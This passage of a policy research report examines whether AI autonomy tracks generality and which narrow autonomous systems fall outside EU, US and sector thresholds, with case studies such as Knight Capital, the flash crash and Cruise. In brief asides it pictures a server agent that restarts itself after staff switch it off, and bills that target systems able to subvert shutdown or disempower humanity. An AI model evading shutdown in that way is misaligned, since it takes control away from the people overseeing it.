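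This component looks like a separate dimension for agents, but the evidence is weak. The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores. It may also reflect one company's priorities more than a property of AI.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this more directly, with hypotheses fixed in advance. The test covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The second was much too small to count as real, so the four work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. They separated only when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, and those factors were strongly correlated.

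Zhu then tried to predict each work benchmark from the other 11. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small, disappeared with some prediction methods, and was about as large for the other eight benchmarks. The data seem to have more than one dimension, but there is no sign that the extra ones are specific to agents.

Other studies differ on the size of the common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, but it uses scores from the same leaderboard as Zhu, so it adds little independent confirmation. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models cognitive tasks with human comparison data, reports only 39% and a second dimension. Earlier studies cited by Zhu found between one and eight factors. The *ADELE technical blog*, about the demand-annotation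 method, attributes such conflicts partly to test batteries that cover too few kinds of ability. If a battery contains few tests of long unaided work, factor analysis can't find a factor for it.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), agents' performance on scientific tasks depended far more on the underlying model than on the software around it. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability accounted for 45% of the explained variation in performance. The software, the detail of the tool descriptions and the category of task together accounted for less than 4%.

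### The Epoch index and time horizons

The closest thing to a direct comparison of general and autonomous capability is between Epoch's index and METR's time horizon. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

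where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

They then used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a line and the rest to check it. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation. The fitted relationship was

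$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

With the horizon in minutes, this gives about three hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

An $R^2$ of 0.85 would be good news for anyone who wanted a single threshold, but it partly reflects which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. A regulator is more likely to be comparing models released in the same year. If the spread in capability shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, and the underlying relationship stays the same, then

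$$R^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{u^2R^2}{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 0.85 falls to 0.26 when the spread in general benchmark scores shrinks to a quarter. This may be why *APTBench* (2025) calls general benchmarks poor predictors of agent performance. Its explanation is that leading models had reached similar scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics but still differed widely on agent tasks, with scores from 15 to over 40 on one test of command-line work.

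Zhu's results also suggest that the dominant factor partly reflects release date. The two were correlated, with an $R^2$ of about 0.5, and adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of that drop is too uncertain to rule out no change.

Some of the correlation between the index and the horizon is built in, because Epoch's benchmarks include software engineering and other agent tasks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) builds a capability score from 30 benchmarks, most of them for agents, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. This supports the view that the same models lead on both kinds of test, though the two scores share some tests.

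Even a strong correlation between autonomy and generality might not last. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives every benchmark score, from a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. But if the contingent explanation is right, autonomy and generality rise together because companies choose to pay for both. A company that wanted to stay below a generality threshold could instead invest in long unaided work in one field, and the past correlation would not predict that change.

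There are already small signs of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things.

### Long tasks in one domain, short ones in another

A model that can work for a long time in one field may need help almost at once in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmark results and found very large gaps:

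| Domain | 50% time horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |

If the best system in software had a 100-minute horizon, the best in computer use would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes. The leading software model could do no better than that in computer use, so the gap between its own two horizons would be at least as wide. With an autonomy threshold of 30 minutes, the same model would be well above the threshold in software and well below it in computer use.

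Inaccurate mouse clicks explain some of the gap. They were involved in over 75% of the failures examined for one computer-use benchmark, often after the agent had made a sensible plan. The multiples are also rough, because METR had to estimate many of the human completion times and had few computer-use benchmarks.

Computer use has since improved a lot. Krsteski and colleagues averaged the best result any agent had achieved on each task. By 2026 the average was 0.71 for navigating desktops and websites, slightly above the 0.68 for research and reasoning. It was 0.97 for calling software functions and 0.80 for programming, but only 0.57 for professional office work. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the scores don't rank the fields exactly, but performance is clearly uneven across them.

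Because of this unevenness, a general score can hide large differences in what a model can do alone. A single autonomy score would hide them too, unless the regulator specified which tasks it covered. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Systems missing from the samples

Almost every system in these studies is a general language model. Epoch AI's December 2025 index lists well over a hundred models, and the most specialised are coding models such as StarCoder 2. It includes no driverless cars, trading programs or warehouse robots. A strong correlation in this sample can't show whether autonomy and generality go together in AI systems as a whole, because the sample omits the systems most likely to depart from the pattern.

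Adding such systems to the index wouldn't help much. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own domain. METR relays Tamay Besiroglu's suggestion that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years, since a person would need that long to match their play. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a system with a capability of zero a horizon of about 0.6 seconds. The formula describes language models, so we shouldn't expect it to work for chess engines.

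METR's comparison includes one purpose-built system, Tesla's driving software. The method was different from the one used for language models, because nobody had set the car tasks of different lengths. METR took the average driving time between disengagements, which are occasions when the software stops driving or the driver takes over. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of $k$ minutes between them, the chance of driving for $t$ minutes without one is $e^{-t/k}$. Setting this to one half gives

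$$t = k \ln 2$$

so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. The data came from drivers who chose when to use the software, perhaps on easy roads, so the true figure could be lower.

The rate of improvement is a little more informative than the level. At a doubling time of four months, a language model's software horizon would grow 32-fold in 20 months, while Tesla's driving horizon would double. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. Both companies' software only drives, so two systems of about equal generality seem to have differed greatly in how long they could go without help. This comparison is only suggestive, because Waymo doesn't publish the data METR needed to include it.

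Across the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored, autonomy and generality have a correlation of about −0.4, but a hand-picked sample that small can't establish a trend.

Burden and colleagues, like METR, test every model without human help, so the data don't measure permission. In real deployments, permission might rise with generality if owners trust better models more, or fall if they watch powerful models more closely.

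### A test that would settle it

A better study would score purpose-built systems and language-model agents on both autonomy and generality, using the same method for all of them. The sample might include 20 language-model agents, 20 vehicles and robots, and 20 programs for trading, industrial control or network management.

To measure generality, evaluators could use one broad list of tasks, give each system a zero for any task it couldn't accept, and count the domains in which it met a common standard. For autonomy, they would need at least two scores: how long the system runs in its own job before it needs a person, and the share of its consequential actions that a person has to approve. The first score wouldn't compare skill across jobs, because an hour of motorway driving isn't as hard as an hour of debugging, but a regulator interested in independence doesn't need that comparison. Evaluators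 would separately record what each system can access.

The most useful result would be an error rate. For an autonomy threshold $a^*$, researchers could look for the generality threshold $g^*$ that sorts the $n$ systems most nearly the same way:

$$E(a^*) = \min_{g^*} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\mathbf{1}[a_i \ge a^*] - \mathbf{1}[g_i \ge g^*]\big|$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false, so $E$ is the share of systems that even the best generality threshold would misclassify. If it misclassified 3 of the 60, a second threshold might not be worth adding, unless those 3 were especially dangerous. If it misclassified 20, generality would be a poor substitute for autonomy. The researchers should report the rate for language-model agents separately, because a single threshold could work well for them but badly for other systems.

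Getting the data would probably be harder than analysing it. Companies treat intervention logs as commercially sensitive, and even a simple comparison can be impossible if one data set is missing, as with Waymo's unpublished figures. Regulators may have to require companies to hand over the logs.

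## Which narrow, highly autonomous systems fall outside the thresholds?

We can tell whether the law covers a particular system by applying the legal definitions to it directly, without intervention logs. Laws built on general capability treat three kinds of system very differently, even when all of them act without supervision: a system trained for one job, a single-task agent running on a large general model, and the same agent running on a small or open model. Some of these systems must also follow rules for cars, markets or weapons, several of which use autonomy as a trigger.

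### Three systems under the general-model laws

The EU's rules on general-purpose models and California's law on frontier AI don't cover a driverless taxi whose software can only drive or a trading algorithm that can only place orders, because both systems are too narrow. The taxi company and the trading firm therefore have no duties under those laws.

A driverless taxi company's legal duties can still depend on how it built its software. Suppose a company trains a broad model that can describe scenes, answer questions and write text, but uses it only in its own cars. The European Commission considers a provider's own model to be on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If the model is still broadly competent, the company has the duties of a general-purpose model provider. A rival whose cars drive identically, but whose software was trained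 only to drive, has none of these duties.

The second case is a hypothetical agent that maintains an online shop's servers. It installs updates, restarts failed programs and deletes old databases without human approval. A small software firm built it on a model that took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI cover the model, and its developer has to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The software firm has a different legal role, as the provider of an AI system.

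The European Commission says in its answers on agents that they are not a separate category and the rules for both systems and models apply to them. But the rules for systems impose duties only if the system does something prohibited, has a high-risk use, or needs a transparency notice because it talks to people or generates content. Every other system is "minimal to no risk" and has no obligations. When the Commission was preparing the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would be in this group. The shop's agent is probably one of them. California's law imposes duties only on developers of frontier models, so the software firm has none under that law either.

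The small firm would take on the heavier role of model provider in one case, when the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the firm sells an agent built on that model there anyway. The firm would then have to evaluate a model that it didn't train and may not be able to inspect.

In the third case, the software firm replaces the large model with an open one. Training a model with 14 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is enough for the EU to treat the model as general-purpose, but not to presume systemic risk. If the developer publishes the weights and releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the firms that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither reduces the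 risk that an agent deletes the wrong database.

A developer can lose this exemption by charging for access or by requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users. The documentation duties would then apply again, but not the risk assessment required for models with systemic risk.

Training a smaller model, with one billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is below the EU's indicative threshold. Unless the model is unusually versatile, nobody has a duty under the general-model rules for either the model or the agent. A model this small may be too weak to manage servers competently, but a careless owner could still use it for that.

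### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A firm that builds an agent often changes the underlying model as well, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of the job. The European Commission considers the firm to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

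where $C_{\text{mod}}$ is the training compute the firm used for the modification and $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the compute that went into the original model.

The test is hard to meet. If the software firm fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of server logs, it would use about $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The threshold for that model is about $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 5,000 times as much, so the firm would have to train on about five trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

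If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold would be about 13 times lower than the one based on its actual training compute, so the firm has some incentive to find out the original figure.

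A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the firm takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified model and has to notify the Commission.

Giving a model tools, a password or permission to work overnight uses no training compute, so a firm can turn a chatbot into an unsupervised agent without approaching the one-third threshold. The test is based on whether a change significantly affects systemic risk, but the Commission explains that principle entirely in terms of further training. A firm that only changed an agent's permissions would therefore have good reason to think it wasn't a provider. One could still argue that it was, because the change significantly affects systemic risk and the test is only indicative.

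### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to covering narrow systems, because they don't require generality. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that already needs an outside safety check. A 2026 amendment moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products.

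Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that screens job applicants is on the list, but a trading algorithm and the shop's server agent are not. A similar server agent could be covered if it served as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure.

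The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, use suitable data, design the system for human oversight and register it. Deployers have duties too, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. A deployer can become the provider by changing the system's purpose. If the shop set a general office agent to rank job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything. This rule fits the way people use agents better than the one-third rule does, but it only works for uses on the list.

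Article 14 requires human oversight proportionate to a system's risks, context of use and "level of autonomy", so a more autonomous hiring agent needs stronger oversight. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class if they don't pose a significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a human assessment. That ground is close to a test of how much autonomy the system is permitted. Another ground is that the system performs a "narrow procedural task", so narrowness can help a system qualify for the exemption. Neither ground exempts a listed system that profiles people, which always remains high-risk.

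The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a more direct autonomy trigger. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It applies in every sector, whatever the size of the model. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Because the rule covers only decisions about individuals, it doesn't apply to an agent that corrupts a shop's stock records.

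### Vehicles

Most of the rules above don't apply directly to cars, including robotaxis, even though the European Commission gives autonomous vehicles as a possible example of high-risk AI. Article 2(2) of the Act leaves vehicles to vehicle-approval law and requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

Vehicle-approval law does use autonomy as a criterion. An EU regulation from 2019 defines a fully automated vehicle as one designed to move autonomously "without any driver supervision", and separate technical rules from 2022 govern the driving systems of such vehicles. The manufacturer must show that the system handles the situations it will meet in its operating area, and must keep reporting on safety once the vehicles are in service. The rules apply according to the autonomy the manufacturer designed for, which is also the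 basis of SAE International's levels.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car behaves.

California issues different permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and opening a service to the public. A company that puts the safety driver back can operate under a permit with less demanding conditions. The state's rules for cars therefore depend on how much autonomy the car is allowed, whereas its law on frontier AI would treat a self-driving taxi the same with or without a safety driver.

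### Trading

The EU's financial markets rules, MiFID II, define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order "with limited or no human intervention". Software that only passes orders on to an exchange doesn't count. Regulators have used this threshold, which is based on the degree of human involvement, since January 2018.

An investment firm that crosses this threshold has to notify its regulator, test its algorithms, set limits on the price and size of orders, and monitor trading in real time. It also needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all outstanding orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This is a checkpoint in the sense used earlier, since the algorithm doesn't determine when it stops.

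These duties would be the same if the firm replaced its algorithm with a large language model, because generality is not part of the definition. MiFID II is therefore good evidence that a legal autonomy threshold can work without a general test of autonomy. It is weaker evidence that this approach would work everywhere, because orders have a standard form and a regulator knows exactly which decisions to ask about. Listing the decisions that matter would be harder for an agent that runs an office.

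US rules rely less on autonomy. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. This applies whether a person or a program sent the order. The derivatives regulator proposed detailed rules for automated trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020, then adopted broader principles for exchanges. The market-access rule shows that a regulator can limit an unsupervised system's effect on a market without deciding how autonomous the system is.

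Both sets of rules apply mainly to professional firms and to securities or other financial instruments. A private individual who runs a bot on a cryptocurrency exchange usually has no duty to test it or install a kill function. In the EU, the exchange must be able to reject clearly erroneous orders, but this does more to protect other traders than to supervise the bot.

### Weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A military drone that is armed, narrow and highly autonomous can therefore fall outside the Act, even though it is deadly. The exclusion depends on the use, so the Act could apply if a police force used the same drone.

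US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers some of the systems that fall outside the thresholds. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including systems that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

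The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. It exempts a supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles, even though the gun picks its own targets, because a person could not react in time. The directive therefore uses autonomy to decide which weapons need senior review, then makes exceptions based on the setting and the target.

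The directive has limits as a model for other regulators. It is an internal policy that binds only the department, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so an agent that attacked computer networks by itself would not be reviewed under it.

### The bills before Congress

None of the main US proposals would do much to regulate narrow systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None has become law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

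The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as California's law does, with the same compute threshold. A large developer must also have had revenue of over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding three years. The taxi, the trading algorithm and the agent on the open model all fall outside these thresholds.

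As in California, autonomy appears only in the definition of catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of property excludes lost equity value, so a frontier model that caused a stock-market crash might not create a catastrophic risk under the bill, even if investors lost far more than the $1 billion threshold.

The July text would also let the regulator raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator could not extend the rules to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

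Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. According to the news release reproduced by Targeted News Service, it targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Licensing the model used by the shop's agent might lead to better testing of that model, but the software firm would choose to remove the agent's approvals after the model was licensed.

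The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in limiting autonomy. It would let a federal body require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The requirement would apply to a company's own use of its models as well as to the products it sells.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the shop's agent ran on a frontier model and damaged another company's systems, the model's developer might have to pay, so it would have a reason to care how its customers supervise agents. That would close part of the gap for the second test case. It would do nothing for the first or third, since the sponsors describe the legislation as setting safety requirements for frontier AI (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs,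 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This second definition doesn't mention breadth, but a system would almost certainly need many skills to meet it.

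Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams reports that the ban extends to programs able to subvert shutdown commands. A narrow system could plausibly do that. The shop's agent restarts programs that stop, and if it learned to restart itself after an employee had switched it off, the ban might cover it even though it is good only at server maintenance. If so, this would be the only one of these proposals likely to cover the third test case. But ordinary software also restarts itself after a crash, so the clause would have to define subversion carefully to avoid banning a lot of harmless code.

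Earlier bills in the U.S. Congress drew the boundary differently. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* covered models above $10^{26}$ operations if they were either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, so a specialised hacking model could have qualified. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a later bill with the same compute threshold but no test of generality, which would have covered even a driving model if it was large enough. Neither bill would have covered narrow systems below that threshold.

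### China's grading

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, suggests grading risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. This separates a property of the system from its setting, which most Western rules don't do. However, that property is intelligence, not autonomy, so an assessor would have to record a lack of supervision under the setting. It also includes a principle of preventing loss of control. The framework is guidance, so a grade doesn't trigger legal duties by itself.

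### The systems set against the rules

The table is based on the laws now in force and the high-risk rules that start in 2027 and 2028. "General-model laws" means the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53.

| System | General-model laws | EU high-risk rules | Other specific rules | Is autonomy a trigger in those other rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trained only to drive | Outside | Only through vehicle law | Vehicle approval and permits | Yes |
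| Investment firm's trading algorithm | Outside | Outside | MiFID II, or the US market-access rule | Yes in the EU, no in the US |
| Individual's cryptocurrency bot, trained only to trade | Outside | Outside | Few, mostly for the exchange | No |
| Hiring agent on a large model | Model inside, agent outside | Inside | EU limits on solely automated decisions | Yes |
| Server agent on a large model | Model inside, agent outside | Outside, unless it protects critical infrastructure | None | Not applicable |
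| Server agent on the 14-billion-parameter open model | Model inside in the EU with light duties, outside in California | Same as above | None | Not applicable |
| Server agent on the one-billion-parameter model | Outside | Same as above | None | Not applicable |
| US military drone that picks its own targets | Outside, if trained only for that | Excluded | Directive 3000.09 | Yes |

### Does sector law fill the gap?

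One reading of the table is that most of the apparent gap isn't real, because the standard examples of narrow autonomy (driverless taxis, trading algorithms and weapons) each have their own rules. Sector regulators know what a system can reach and what a failure looks like, so they can require a kill function on a trading desk and a safe stop on a motorway. A general autonomy threshold would add a second regulator who knew less about either field. Systems without special rules may lack them because legislators looked at their uses and judged them low-risk.

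The other reading is that sector law covers the autonomous systems people worried about ten years ago. The three server agents do the same job, with the same access and lack of supervision. In two of the three cases, nobody has to assess what the agent might do before it starts work. In the third, the duty falls on a model developer who may never hear of the shop. Most agents that order stock, send marketing emails or reorganise files would be in the same position. The 85% estimate is also old. The Commission made it while preparing a proposal published in 2021, before companies could buy a general model and give it free access to their computers.

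General law still applies to these agents. The shop can sue the software firm for breach of contract, and data-protection law requires the shop to keep customers' information secure. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But they compensate individuals and don't cover property used only for business, so the shop couldn't claim for its own database. These laws may encourage care, but they don't require anyone to test the agent or install an off switch.

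The first reading seems right about robotaxis and professional securities trading, and mostly right about weapons, at least in the countries whose rules are covered here. The second reading seems right that many software agents are left over. How much that matters depends on how many of them have access to anything important.

The European Commission calls its views on agents preliminary, so the question is still open, and a ruling on a borderline case would help. A regulator could decide whether the firm that removed the approvals from the server agent, which runs on an open model, significantly changed the model's systemic risk even though it used no training compute. If it did, the modifier rule would cover at least some agents because of their permissions; otherwise, legislators would know that closing the gap needed a new rule. A similar ruling on a hiring agent could settle whether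 a "narrow procedural task" can include hundreds of steps that nobody checks.

A ruling wouldn't show how common such agents are. To find out, a regulator could sample perhaps 1,000 business agents that act without approval, record what each can access, and count how many have no specific safety duty before deployment. Sector law would be adequate if nearly all the agents without such a duty could only rearrange calendars, but if a tenth of them could move large sums or delete other people's records, leaving them outside the thresholds would be hard to defend.

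## How much harm does autonomy do without generality?

The thresholds leave out the shop's server agent, which would hardly matter if the agent could only do small, repairable damage. Official investigations of trading programs and driverless cars can partly show how much damage narrow systems have done when running by themselves. Whether a general model becomes riskier when its owner gives it more freedom is a separate question, and answering it takes experiments that vary the model's freedom while keeping the model the same.

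### Two trading failures

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million after its order-routing program ran out of control for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to one server. A technician had copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function, so customer orders sent to the eighth server set off that function.

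The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter the function relied on and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders, turning 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stocks it didn't own.

Each trade cost Knight only about $115 on average. A person approving one trade every ten seconds, day and night, would have needed 15 months to get through them all. The program could only route orders, but it could do this much damage because it acted without approval.

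Knight had people watching, and its systems sent staff 97 emails identifying the error before the market opened. But the company hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff then saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to any control that could stop orders. The SEC found that Knight had broken the market-access rule, which already required such controls. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

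The flash crash of 6 May 2010 didn't require a software fault. According to the US market regulators' joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as the price fell rapidly.

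A rule based on volume can feed on itself. Suppose that other traders resell what they buy, so that each contract the program sells adds $m$ contracts to that minute's trading. If $V$ is the volume without the program, its sales $s$ in the next minute are

$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V + m\,s_t)$$

With $m = 5$, sales settle at about 1.8 times the rate they would have without this feedback. Above about $m = 11$, they keep accelerating until something else stops them.

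High-frequency traders, whose programs account for a large share of trading, didn't cause the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between the traders' buying and price movements was the same as on the previous three days. But the traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

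An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price then stabilised and began to recover. Some individual shares and funds kept falling, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their level a few minutes earlier. Most prices were close to normal within 36 minutes of the start of the sale, so the damage was mostly temporary, although people who sold at the lowest prices could lose money unless the exchange cancelled their trades.

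### A robotaxi and a worm

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. According to the *Consent Order* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the taxi braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath. The taxi stopped, then started moving again, dragging them about 20 feet.

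Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after many crashes, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. All 950 copies of the driverless software had the same defect. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It fixed the problem with a software update.

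Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to the regulator and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA* that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide after California regulators called its cars a danger to the public.

The internet worm of November 1988 was autonomous software with no generality. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote it to break into computers and copy itself onto them. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. A computer that the worm tried to infect 700 times could end up with about 100 extra copies.

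The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machines. Computers around the country crashed or stopped responding, and the clean-up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

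### Waymo's safety record

High autonomy in a narrow domain can also be safe, and the best evidence for this is Waymo's record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
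|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These are Waymo's own calculations, and the company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. For example, it raises the human injury rate because it assumes people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

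An independent study also found a large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It excludes duplicate and trivial reports and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

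IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise or any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The figures also don't isolate the effect of autonomy, since they compare Waymo's software with human drivers rather than comparing the same software with and without a safety driver. In the study, 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened under supervision, but comparing the supervised and driverless crash rates would also require the supervised mileage.

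### Is there a ceiling on the harm?

Narrow systems plausibly have a ceiling on the harm they can do. They have few available actions, so engineers can list most of the ways they fail, and they can't plan around an obstacle. The Future of Life Institute relies on similar reasoning when it puts a mediocre trading bot in a low tier. As a rough model, the total harm from a malfunction is

$$H = N \times r \times T \times h$$

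where $N$ is the number of copies running, $r$ is how many harmful actions each takes per minute, $T$ is how many minutes pass before someone stops them, and $h$ is the average harm per action. A narrow system can't think of a more damaging action, which would raise $h$, or look for a way to avoid being switched off, which would raise $T$.

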